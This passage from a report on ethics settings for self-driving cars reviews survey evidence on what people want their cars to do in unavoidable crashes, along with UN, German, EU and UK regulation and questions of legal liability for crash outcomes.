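| 6 | 393 | How likely they were to buy a car with and without such a law, out of 100 | Median 21 with the law, 59 without |

In the second study, approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved, until it matched the 76% in the first. So people generally approved of death-minimising cars and were happy for others to have them, but didn't want to buy one. Bonnefon and colleagues compare these people to parents who object to compulsory vaccination because they focus on the small risk to their own child, and conclude that regulation may be necessary, even though it could put buyers off.

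They also warn that the gap in the sixth study reflects opinion at the very start of a public debate and may not last. The study shows that people disliked one particular law, but it didn't include a personal setting as the alternative. "Without such a law", the manufacturer could pick the setting instead of the owner.

Later surveys found the same split between what people want for others and for themselves. Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, asked a broad sample of 1,006 Americans whether a car should put passengers first, put pedestrians first or give neither priority. People were significantly more likely to choose passengers when asked about a car for their own use, even if they would only be renting it. The split might therefore persist if robotaxis replace private cars.

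In Gill's study, the 24% who were keenest to buy a driverless car were more likely than the rest to want cars to put passengers first, including cars owned by other people. If they are the first to buy, owners' choices in the early years could be more selfish than a survey of the whole public would suggest.

Whether people usually ride with family also affects which car they would buy. *Causes of Social Dilemma*, which compares American and Japanese respondents, reports that Japanese people who usually ride with their families would not buy a car that minimises deaths. Japanese respondents' interest in a car that protects its passengers did not depend on whether they usually rode with others.

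But other results suggest that selfishness has limits. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked people in Germany to imagine themselves as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In the first of their five experiments, 325 participants chose between killing the passenger and killing one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Those in the passenger's role were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, but across the experiments most people in every role accepted the sacrifice when it would save many lives. In a further experiment, the researchers used indirect questions to check whether people were only trying to look good, and found no sign that they were.

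This evidence is about what people think a car should do, not what they would buy. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China about both, using a scenario with one passenger and five pedestrians.

| Design | Would design the car this way | Would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice the few to save the many | 55.7% | 44.1% |
| Minimise the highest risk of death | 58.3% | 55.7% |
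| Always protect the owner | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| Protect the owner against pedestrians, but save the larger group of pedestrians | 83.9% | 77.4% |

The last design, by far the most popular, protects its owner whenever it must choose between the owner's life and the lives of pedestrians, no matter how many pedestrians there are. It differs from the purely selfish car, which buyers disliked about as much as the utilitarian one, only when the owner is safe either way. Many people who rejected a car described as putting its owner first accepted one that would make the same choice in the scenario they had just read. Sui showed everyone the four designs in the same order, with the popular one last, which may have helped it. Still, these answers hardly prove that buyers would reject a selfish car if a manufacturer described it attractively.

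### What people chose in Britain and Japan

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing a personal setting. They surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan, and described three settings: always save the most people, always save the car's occupants, and always save pedestrians.

When Takaguchi and colleagues asked which setting every car should have, 55.3% of British respondents chose saving the most people and 54.6% of Japanese respondents chose saving pedestrians. They think the Japanese result fits the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster, although the clusters in that survey hardly differed on pedestrians and passengers. Answers about people's own cars were fairly similar.

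| Setting wanted for their own car | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Save pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Save the occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |

The remaining few wanted the car to choose at random. Respondents were much less selfish than Gogoll and Müller's argument predicts. In the five-to-one example, the first two settings save the five. If owners chose settings in these proportions, the average person's risk would be about 2.1 units in the UK and 1.7 in Japan, compared with 1 under the mandate and 5 if everyone were selfish.

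But the answers were easy to shift. When respondents imagined a young relative who would often be in the car, 57% of the British and 40.2% of the Japanese chose to save the occupants. That alone would push the British average above 3 units. When they imagined the relative would often be a pedestrian, 50% of the British and 74.3% of the Japanese chose to save pedestrians. Most children are both passengers and pedestrians, so a parent's choice might depend on which risk a salesperson or a recent news story had brought to mind.

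Takaguchi and colleagues also asked people to choose between pairs of cars with different settings and prices. On average, British respondents disliked a change from saving the most people to saving the occupants as much as a price rise of about £3,170, so the results don't suggest that the average British buyer would pay extra for a car that puts its occupants first. They disliked a change to saving pedestrians as much as a rise of £10,700. In Japan, saving pedestrians was worth about £4,180 more than saving the most people. The British figure for pedestrians is shaky because prices in the experiment never differed by more than £8,000, so the statistical model had to extrapolate.

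### The utility paradox

People in the same survey rated how likely they would be to buy a driverless car if every car had to have the same setting. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Setting required in every car | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 5.13 | 5.66 |
| Save the most people | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| Save pedestrians | 3.58 | 4.77 |
| Save the occupants | 4.13 | 4.12 |

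Every mandate lowered people's willingness to buy. Takaguchi and colleagues use the term "utility paradox" for the risk that a rule meant to minimise deaths will lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. They conclude that a personal setting would probably lead to the most sales and save the most lives. They think it should therefore appeal to both utilitarians and people who value free choice for its own sake.

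In the UK, though, a mandate to save the occupants was no more attractive than one to save the most people, so buyers there don't seem to have objected to minimising deaths in particular. They disagreed about the right setting, and any mandate disappointed many of them.

The case for a personal setting also depends on comparing demand when owners choose with demand when a setting is imposed, which the survey didn't quite do. When no setting was mentioned, 74% of British respondents said they were likely to buy a driverless car. If all cars had to save their occupants, 47% said so. But the 74% doesn't measure demand under free choice, because respondents didn't yet know that settings existed. They had read that driverless cars would cut accidents by 90–94%, but they hadn't yet seen the pictures of cars choosing whom to kill. Some of the drop may come from learning that cars could make such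 choices, and buyers offered a menu of settings would learn the same thing.

When the survey offered a choice, it asked which setting people preferred, not whether they would buy the car. The closest measure of willingness to buy when owners choose is the share who said they were likely to buy under at least one of the three mandates, which was 76.9% in the UK and 78.9% in Japan. But those people were imagining that every other car had the same setting. Someone happy to buy a car that saves pedestrians when all cars do so might feel differently if her neighbours could buy cars that put their occupants first.

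If the drop is real, it matters a lot. Suppose driverless cars cut deaths by 90%, and u is the share of drivers who switch to them. The deaths that remain, as a share of today's, are:

remaining deaths = 1 − 0.9u

With 74% uptake, deaths would be 1 − 0.666, or about 33% of today's level. With 47% uptake, they would be 1 − 0.423, or about 58%. Even if the mandatory setting prevented every death involving a driverless car, the 53% of people still driving themselves would leave deaths at 53% of today's level, well above the 33% with 74% uptake.

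A much smaller loss of buyers could also cancel the benefit of a mandate. If the mandatory setting prevented 5% of the deaths that driverless cars still caused, a fall in uptake from 74% to 73.6% would cancel that gain.

This calculation makes several assumptions:

- People buy what they say they would buy.
- Each buyer replaces an average share of today's dangerous driving, and everyone else goes on driving as before.
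- Deaths fall in proportion to uptake, and by as much as accidents do.
- The 74% who were likely to buy when nobody had mentioned settings would still buy if they could choose one.

The first and last assumptions are the weakest. Survey respondents have just spent several minutes thinking about crash dilemmas, while someone buying a car may care more about the price.

The utility paradox is also temporary, because it applies only while people can still choose to drive themselves. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest starting with a personal setting and moving to a mandatory one once driverless cars have replaced most or all other cars. Owners would have free choice while uptake matters most, and lose it when nearly every car has a setting and universal selfishness would do the most damage. The change would be politically difficult, because by then millions of owners would be used to choosing.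 Takaguchi and colleagues also mention subsidies, and estimate that about £4,000 per car might persuade Japanese buyers to accept one that saves the most people.

### A default with limited choice

In *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, the philosopher Paul Formosa defends a legal default with limited user control, a compromise between a mandate and free choice.

A default works if most owners keep it. In the five-to-one example, suppose the default minimises deaths and a share s of owners switch to a selfish setting. The average person's risk is then 1 + 4s times what it would be if no one switched. That is 1.4 times if a tenth of owners switch, and 3 times if half do.

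Gill found little reason to rely on a default alone. Respondents whose car gave nobody priority by default were no less likely to choose passenger protection than those whose car had no default. Telling people that most others had not put passengers first didn't make them less likely to choose it either, and neither did making each owner's choice public. But the survey was a hard test for a default because it asked people to pick a setting, and on the road a default would mostly affect owners who never open the menu.

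Limits are more dependable because they also bind owners who open the settings menu. If owners could value a passenger's life at no more than 1.5 times a stranger's, a car with one passenger would always save two or more strangers instead, provided the deaths on each side were certain. The owner could decide only when the numbers were equal, and in those cases universal selfishness doesn't raise total deaths. Such a limit would therefore remove most of the prisoner's dilemma while leaving owners some choice.

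It would also suit public opinion fairly well. Only 23% of people in the second study by Bonnefon and colleagues wanted a car to sacrifice its passenger for one pedestrian, but most approved of the sacrifice when it would save a larger group. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest investigating a similar rule that would favour the occupants when the numbers are close and otherwise save the most people.

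But even when the totals are equal, the risk can be distributed unequally. If owners choose to protect themselves in one-to-one cases, someone who never rides in a car bears part of the risk they avoid and gets no benefit.

A stricter version would let owners change the setting only to accept more danger themselves. Nobody could then use the choice to put strangers at greater risk, and there would be no prisoner's dilemma. But it would offer nothing to buyers who want more protection than the default gives them, the people a mandate is most likely to put off. Wider limits might attract more of these buyers, but would also put other people at more risk. None of these surveys asked people whether they would buy a car with a limited choice of settings, so they can't show how wide the limits would need to be.

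## How likely are local or owner-selected settings?

Owners can choose a setting only if a manufacturer offers one and the law allows it. Regional settings require a government or a company that wants cars to behave differently in different places. Either arrangement might therefore never happen, even if it is a good idea.

The reasons to expect neither local nor owner-selected settings are mostly commercial. Testing and approving one product costs less than testing and approving several, regulators are writing common rules, and companies dislike publicity about whom their cars would sacrifice. Most driverless cars are also taxis, with no private owner on board. These reasons count much more against owner-selected settings than against local ones.

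### The cost of offering a choice

A manufacturer that offers three settings has to show that the car is safe in all three. The extra work depends on how often the setting changes what the car does. If a fleet drives N miles without a death, its true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about 3/N deaths per mile. To show in this way that its cars kill no more often than American drivers did in 2013, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would need:

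N = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's whole fleet had driven about that far without a human driver by June 2026. Three settings that each changed everyday driving would need about 825 million miles in total.

A setting that mattered only in unavoidable crashes would add far less testing, because the car would drive nearly all its test miles the same way whichever option the owner picked. The company would mostly have to rerun its simulations of rare crashes. So the cost of testing is a good reason to expect driverless cars to offer few driving styles, but a weak reason to expect that owners will have no choice of crash setting.

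Selling one product everywhere is also more profitable when one approval opens many markets. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council warned that an EU committee could allow hands-off driving across Europe based on a single country's decision. Safety campaigners see that as a loophole, but it would also give manufacturers a reason not to build a different car for each country.

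### What Mercedes said

Manufacturers seldom discuss whom their cars would protect, and the reaction to one Mercedes-Benz manager's remarks shows why. In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at the company, told *Car and Driver* that if a car could definitely save one person, it should save the one inside it. After hostile headlines, Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, issued a correction saying that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives, and that it had not decided to favour passengers.

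Despite the correction, Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, still cites the original statement as the kind of announcement that the law must stop. He also reports that Germany responded to the statement with a regulation known as the "Mercedes rule", which forbids cars to put their occupants first.

If a company offered "protect me first" as a menu option, it would be repeating von Hugo's answer in every car it sold. Fear of publicity makes such a visible choice unlikely, but outsiders can't tell from its absence which setting the company has picked. Surveys suggest that many buyers want a car that protects its passengers, so a company could build in that priority and advertise it only as a high level of safety.

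### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that coordinates vehicle rules approved two regulations on automated driving with closely matching technical content. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, records twelve votes for the global regulation, including those of the United States, China, Japan, the UK and the EU. Three countries abstained.

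UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists preventing "fragmented national approaches" as one of the rules' aims. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives members of the 1958 agreement six months from 30 July to object to Regulation 185, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of them object.

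The global regulation doesn't bind anyone directly. Each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it, and can give written reasons if it decides not to, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Countries may also keep stricter rules. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

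Both instruments require a general level of safety. According to another law firm's summary, Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, follow traffic rules, and create no unreasonable risk to its occupants or other road users. The manufacturer faces few pass-or-fail tests but has to make a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the car meets this standard) and then monitor its cars on the road.

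The clause closest to an ethics setting applies when a collision is unavoidable and requires the car to "aim to mitigate its severity". Sidley quotes this from the draft and notes that the requirements are qualitative, with no numerical limits. Neither Sidley's account nor UN News's mentions moral dilemmas, user-selected priorities or a ranking of people. These summaries may omit some clauses, but they would probably not omit a rule about whose life to prioritize.

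On its own, the clause on severity allows most of the designs that philosophers argue about. In the three-path case, braking makes the collision less severe by slowing the car, and steering into the barrier does so by lowering the expected deaths. Another clause forbids driving that causes a collision, which arguably counts against both swerves, since the car would hit something it could have missed. A company could still defend either braking or the barrier in its safety case.

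Users' powers concern switching the system on and off. The car must tell a user at once whether an attempt to activate the system has worked. Most of the proposals on users that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for the next phase of work are about safely handing control back to them. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC, for example, want some systems to begin a handover only if the user is available to drive. The list of topics for that phase includes an unexplained item, "software parameter adaptation", but nothing on choosing between people.

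Negotiators did discuss whose safety counts, but the dispute was about animals. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs' session report, some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to look at the proposal again later.

### German and European law on unavoidable harm

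Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving goes further. Under the provision Kirchmair quotes, a driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

Kirchmair objects that this leaves moral dilemmas largely unregulated. Parliament adopted the German Ethics Commission's ban on distinguishing between people by personal features, but not its general ban on offsetting. Nor did it require cars to save as many people as possible. If there were no barrier in the three-path case, the Act wouldn't settle whether the car may mount the pavement and endanger one bystander to spare two pedestrians, although the commission's rules would forbid it.

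Kirchmair thinks legislators have to answer the question, because companies and private individuals have no right to make life-and-death decisions for others outside an emergency. He also argues that the duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights gives minimising harm an important role, possibly even when that means offsetting. He concedes that the legislature had some excuse for its caution, since the commission's own experts disagreed. But if the law leaves the question open, the manufacturer still has to program something, and so makes the decision Kirchmair says it should not make.

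The Mercedes rule came in a decree of 24 June 2022. It forbids a car to prioritize its occupants' protection over other people's when it can avoid endangering the occupants only by endangering those people.

Six weeks later, very similar wording became EU law. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a fully automated vehicle may not weigh people by personal characteristics when some risk to life is unavoidable. It also may not put the protection of people inside the vehicle ahead of that of people outside. The regulation covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, as well as automated parking.

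| Rules | Ranking people by personal features | Putting passengers before people outside | Causing one death to prevent several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2021 Act and 2022 decree | Banned | Banned | No explicit rule |
| EU, 2022 regulation | Banned | Banned | No explicit rule |
| United States, federal | No rule | No rule | No rule |

The quick spread of the German wording is good evidence that regulators harmonise even on moral questions. It also means that European manufacturers can no longer leave the ethics of crashes out of their specifications.

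### China, Japan and the United States

China, Japan and the United States helped lead the work on the UN rules, but none of them seems to want cars to follow local opinion about whom to save. The Chinese representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that China's regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), which reproduces the report of the meeting, mentions no provision on whom to save. Japan's recent proposals concern systems in which a single AI model does all the driving, and lamps that would show when a car is driving itself.

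The United States has no federal regulation of automated driving comparable to the EU's. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, is intended to replace the current state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027. One proposed chapter covers obeying the laws of several jurisdictions, but no chapter title mentions choosing between people.

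### Will settings differ between regions?

In a weak sense, ethics settings already differ by region. A car that put its passengers first in an unavoidable crash would break EU law but no federal regulation in the United States.

Software also varies by market because the law requires it. The EU regulation requires cars to follow the traffic rules of the country they are in, and manufacturers must define the places and conditions in which their system works. A car that can load Dutch priority rules could just as easily load a Dutch weight for cyclists' safety, so a regional setting would take little extra engineering.

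Draft guidance on the UN rules leaves some room for local settings. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply the standard of a competent and careful driver, "accounting for national specificities", as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it. A careful driver may leave more space for cyclists in one country than in another. Regional differences in how cars distribute everyday risk are therefore likely, and manufacturers will probably describe them as adaptation to local traffic.

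Regional differences in whom a car protects in a crash are less likely, since a company can often satisfy several laws with one setting. If Europe bans putting passengers first and America has no rule, a car that gives equal weight to passengers and people outside the car is legal in both. The company would need a strong reason to program a second version for America that puts passengers first, and to defend it in court there.

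That solution fails if two laws contradict each other, because no single setting could obey both. Suppose one country banned offsetting and another required cars to minimise deaths. In the three-path case without the barrier, cars would have to brake in the first country and mount the pavement in the second.

Kirchmair's account of European law suggests how such a conflict might arise. Most German legal scholars think the German constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids offsetting. He argues that the European Convention doesn't forbid it, and that Germany's history and Kantian tradition give other countries little reason to be as cautious. Austrian lawyers already disagree on this point. The EU regulation sets common approval rules but lets member states regulate the safety of these vehicles in traffic, so a national rule may be possible.

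Still, governments have so far avoided the question, and a legislature gains little by deciding in advance which innocent people a car may kill. There is perhaps a one-in-six chance that a major manufacturer will openly sell cars with different crash priorities in different markets by 2035. A fatal crash that exposed the gap in the law could raise that chance.

Settings based on the preferences in the Moral Machine are much less likely. The German and European bans on using personal characteristics already rule out rankings by age, sex and social status, and no government has proposed one. The chance that a major market will require such a ranking by 2035 is probably below 2%.

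Self-driving cars are unlikely to rank victims differently to suit each region's culture, but they are likely to adapt to local differences in law and everyday driving.

### Who would choose in a robotaxi?

Personal settings face an extra obstacle because the largest driverless services are fleets. A Waymo passenger may ride in a car for 15 minutes and never use it again. The company owns and maintains the car and decides what its software does.

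A fleet operator could let passengers choose an ethics setting through its app, but it would gain little from doing so. After a death, it would have to explain why it had let a customer decide how much the victim's life counted. The victim might also be a customer, since people who take robotaxis walk on the same streets.

European approval rules don't require self-driving cars to give occupants much control. Occupants must be able to request a stop and, if the system relies on remote staff, to call them. Some vehicles may carry an operator who can change the route or stopping points but may not drive. The rules don't provide for anyone on board to change whose safety comes first.

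The argument from fleet ownership would be weaker if many people bought their own driverless cars. The EU regulation already covers vehicles with a driver's seat that can switch between human and automated driving, but only for its approved uses. A private owner keeps the same car for years and might expect to adjust its settings.

The argument doesn't count against regional settings. A local authority can easily regulate a fleet that works in one city, and the fleet's operator could give every car the same new setting overnight.

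### Driving styles already on sale

Tesla lets owners choose how its cars drive. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing Hurry profile. Tesla also offers a cautious profile called Sloth.

In response to Mad Max, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information and that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, it had opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the software had run red lights and broken other rules.

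Nobody asks a Tesla owner to choose between a passenger and a pedestrian. But a style can still change a stranger's chance of survival. A car's stopping distance is roughly:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration. Suppose the delay is half a second and the deceleration 8 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h the car needs 19 metres to stop, and at 60 km/h it needs about 26. If a pedestrian steps out 19 metres ahead, the slower car stops just in time, while the faster one hits her at about 37 km/h. Over a 10-kilometre trip at a steady speed, the faster style saves its passenger two minutes.

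In the simple cost function from the start of this report, a hurried style raises the weight on delay relative to expected harm. Speed puts both the passenger and the pedestrian at more risk, so this isn't the same as valuing the passenger's life more. But only the passenger has a seat belt and saves the two minutes. Other choices shift risk between people more directly, such as driving closer to cyclists to keep further from trucks.

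A driving style is therefore in effect an ethics setting whenever it makes one person safer by putting another at more risk. A style that puts a stranger at more risk mainly to save the passenger time falls just outside this definition, but it raises the same moral objection. Softer acceleration on an empty road affects only comfort.

Driverless cars may not offer as much choice as Tesla's example, which relies on a human driver to take responsibility for the profile. The UN rules would also require a driverless car to obey traffic laws, so a profile that routinely broke the speed limit would be hard to approve. Milder styles, such as a longer following distance or fewer lane changes, could still be allowed. If private driverless cars become common, it is more likely than not that some will offer these.

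### Will owners choose whose life comes first?

European law already forbids the most marketable kind of explicit crash setting, one that favors the car's passengers. On the ethical knob that Contissa and colleagues proposed, any position above 0.5 gives a passenger's life more weight than a stranger's. The EU regulation appears to exclude all of those positions in the vehicles it covers.

Positions from 0 to 0.5 might still be legal, because they treat people outside the car at least as well as its passengers. In the three-path case, all of these positions would send the car into the barrier, because it switches to the pavement only above 0.56. The owner's choice would matter only in other crashes, and only for deciding whether to accept more danger than an impartial car would impose.

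Outside Europe the law is less restrictive, but a company that offered the setting would still have to draw attention to deaths that its cars will almost never cause and take some responsibility for its customers' choices. It could instead give passengers extra protection without asking them to choose. The software would be simple to write, but the chance that a major manufacturer will sell a driverless car with an owner-selected crash priority by 2035 is probably below 5%.

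The most likely exception would be an option to protect other people first. It would be the easiest version to defend in public, and some buyers in Japan might want it, since most respondents in Takaguchi and colleagues' survey there wanted their own car to save pedestrians.

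## Who answers for a death under each arrangement?

Manufacturers may never offer an owner-selected crash setting, partly because they fear blame. Suppose one does, and in the three-path case the car mounts the pavement and kills the bystander. The bystander's family will want to know who was at fault, whether anyone will go to prison and who will pay them.

Moral responsibility, criminal liability and the duty to pay compensation for a death can fall on different parties. Moral responsibility depends on who made the choice and what they could foresee. Criminal liability requires a prosecutor to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, usually one involving intent or serious carelessness. A duty to pay compensation is easier to establish and can fall on somebody who did nothing wrong, such as an insurer.

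### The necessity defence

Contissa and colleagues compare how a human driver, a programmer and a passenger who had set the ethical knob could defend themselves in court. All three might plead necessity, the defence that they had to do something normally illegal to avoid serious harm. The rules differ between countries, but usually the defendant must have faced a present danger of serious injury that they didn't cause and couldn't otherwise avoid. The harm they did must also be proportionate to that danger.

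The table shows how Contissa and colleagues assess a decision to stay on course in three kinds of crash.

| Who dies if the car stays on course | Who dies if it swerves | Human driver | Programmer | Passenger who set the knob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians | One passer-by | Defensible | Doubtful | Knob has no effect, so the car should minimise deaths |
| One pedestrian | The person in the car | Can plead necessity | Depends on the country | May be able to plead necessity |
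| Several pedestrians | The person in the car | Can plead necessity | Not defensible | May be able to plead necessity |

A driver who did nothing to create the danger can defend her decision not to swerve. If swerving would have killed a passer-by, she can say that she let the pedestrians die rather than deliberately kill someone else. If it would have killed her, she can plead necessity, even if several people died so that she could live.

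The programmer can't use either argument so easily. "Stay on course" and "swerve" are both instructions that somebody wrote in advance, so neither counts as merely letting people die. The programmer's own life isn't in danger, and countries disagree about whether people may plead necessity when they kill one stranger to save another.

A passenger who set the knob might regain the plea, because her own life is at stake. But she could still owe damages to the victim's family and pay a higher insurance premium. The plea also might not cover a very selfish setting.

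Her plea looks weaker in the three-path case. She is safe whether the car brakes or mounts the pavement, so nobody has to die to save her. She can say that she had no duty to hit a barrier for the sake of strangers, but that only helps to defend braking, and her car steered at a bystander instead.

Lawyers disagree about why necessity is a defence, and a selfish owner has trouble using it on either view. Some treat it as an excuse, meaning that the act was wrong but the person was under too much pressure to be blamed for it. An owner who picked a setting at home was under no such pressure. Others treat it as a justification, meaning that the act was lawful because it avoided a greater evil. That could cover an owner who calmly chose an impartial setting, but hardly one whose setting kills two people to save one.

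English courts have been reluctant to accept necessity as a defence to killing. In 1884 two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a dying companion were convicted of murder. In 2000 the Court of Appeal did allow surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation was certain to kill the weaker one, because otherwise both would soon have died. So the defence can cover a decision made calmly and in advance. But a bystander on the pavement differs from the weaker twin, who was going to die anyway and whose dependence on her sister endangered them both.

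Contissa and colleagues cite the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who rejects utilitarian programming because the law doesn't generally allow killing an innocent person to save others. He hoped that legal principles could settle how to program cars even if people disagreed about morality. *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* argues that his answer doesn't achieve this.

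### When the manufacturer chooses

If the manufacturer chooses the setting, it can't blame the owner or the legislature for the choice. Nyholm contrasts how two companies reacted to crashes in 2016. Google accepted partial responsibility after one of its cars hit a bus in California. Tesla promised to improve its sensors but didn't accept responsibility when a man died after his car, on Autopilot, failed to detect a white truck.

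Programmers have less excuse than drivers because they have time to think. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, describes a car waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it. A truck is about to hit the car from behind, so the car turns right to escape. The truck goes through the gap and kills two of the children. A human driver who did this in a panic would probably get some sympathy. But Lin thinks a court could treat a programmer's decision as premeditated homicide if she had foreseen the result, and as gross negligence if she hadn't.

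Another possibility is that the programmer considered the case and reasonably concluded that getting out of the way would prevent far more injuries than it caused. Engineers who design motorway barriers also know that some drivers will die hitting them. The company's best defence would be a written record showing that it had considered people outside the car as well as its customers.

The victim may also be the passenger. Lin imagines a car that drives its owner off a cliff to avoid a school bus. He thinks this sacrifice might be noble if the owner had agreed to it, but criminal if they had never been told it was possible. A manufacturer that programs its cars to hit the barrier in the three-path case would therefore be wise to tell buyers, even though this would hurt sales.

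### Does a personal setting move the blame?

Lin (2014) argues in *Here's a terrible idea* that a manufacturer that lets owners choose the setting to avoid these problems merely passes responsibility to the customer, who may then be solely to blame for a death. He adds that an injury resulting from the owner's setting "may be premeditated if it's foreseen".

This is too harsh on most owners. Suppose one road death in a thousand involves a choice that the setting could affect, an invented figure that is probably too high. At the American death rate for 2013, an owner would have about a one-in-180,000 chance of being in such a crash over 500,000 miles. She can foresee that her setting might kill someone, but it almost certainly won't.

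A manufacturer that sells a million of these cars should expect five or six such crashes. It can't know who will die, but it can be nearly certain that somebody's setting will affect the outcome of a crash. Lin's point about foresight therefore counts more against the company that offers the option than against the customer who picks it.

Contissa and colleagues would hold both the passenger and the manufacturer liable if the knob allows an illegal choice. Otherwise, they think the manufacturer should have no more liability than the maker of an ordinary car, a limit that might encourage companies to sell driverless cars.

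It's also not always clear that the car's user chose the setting. She may have kept the factory default, bought the car second-hand or borrowed it from someone who preferred egoistic mode. Even a user who set the knob deliberately couldn't have known where its tipping point would be in a given crash, so it would be hard to prove that she had accepted the bystander's death.

Nyholm suggests that limited choice could make it easier to hold owners responsible for bad outcomes. People seem willing to blame a human who had some control. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study of almost 5,000 people, who blamed the human driver more than the car when both had made mistakes. McManus and Rutchick, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, found that changing a car's technological features affected how responsible its buyer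 seemed for a fatal crash.

People are more forgiving of someone who had no control. *Survey Sunday* (Borrás, 2026) reports a poll on the car news site Electrek about who should be responsible when a driverless taxi fails. Only 102 of nearly 3,000 votes, about 3.5%, were for the person in the driver's seat. The voters were volunteers, so the exact figure is unreliable.

A personal setting would therefore probably make the owner a defendant alongside the company. The owner would bear some of the moral blame and might be prosecuted for an extreme choice, but the company would still have designed the options, estimated the risks and sold the car.

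### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

In British law, a company is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person who is in a position to take control while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge", and can't be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car drives.

The protection ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, a badly parked car that the user has left, or tampering that makes the car drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

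Choosing an option from the car's own menu isn't on that list. Read literally, the Act would protect an owner whose selfish setting sent her car on to the pavement, provided she was the user-in-charge at the time. A prosecutor might point out that the Act otherwise treats her as the driver and attributes the car's behaviour to her unless it is "not in fact so brought about". If she selected the setting, she arguably did bring it about. But that section is subject to the immunity, so the argument would probably fail. Ministers could respond by using their power to change how existing traffic laws apply to users-in-charge.

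Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", often its manufacturer, with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. If the car had an ethics knob, this company would presumably have to show that the car was safe enough at every setting. If it wasn't, the government could suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

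The Act's toughest penalties are for hiding safety information. Giving the government false information, or failing to provide what it requires, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who go along with the concealment can be guilty too. A company might commit this offence by concealing a passenger-first setting, but would not if it disclosed the setting and still got authorisation.

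A separate, earlier law from 2018 makes insurers responsible for paying the victim, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains. A bystander's family could therefore get compensation without first proving who chose the setting. The 2024 Act's rules on authorisation were still not in force in May 2026, and nobody can be a user-in-charge until the government authorises a car.

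### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive covers software as well as physical goods. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

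Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), in the version prepared for signature, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, so it protects bystanders as well as buyers. The recitals say that a warning can't make a defective product safe, so a manufacturer couldn't defend a dangerous setting just by showing that the owner had ticked a box.

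Other provisions make a personal setting even less useful as a shield:

- The manufacturer's liability to a victim doesn't shrink because a third party, such as the owner, helped to cause the harm.
- A contract with the owner can't limit what the manufacturer owes the victim.
- Courts must presume a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The EU's existing ban on putting passengers first would probably count as such a rule, so a knob that went above 0.5 would be an easy target.

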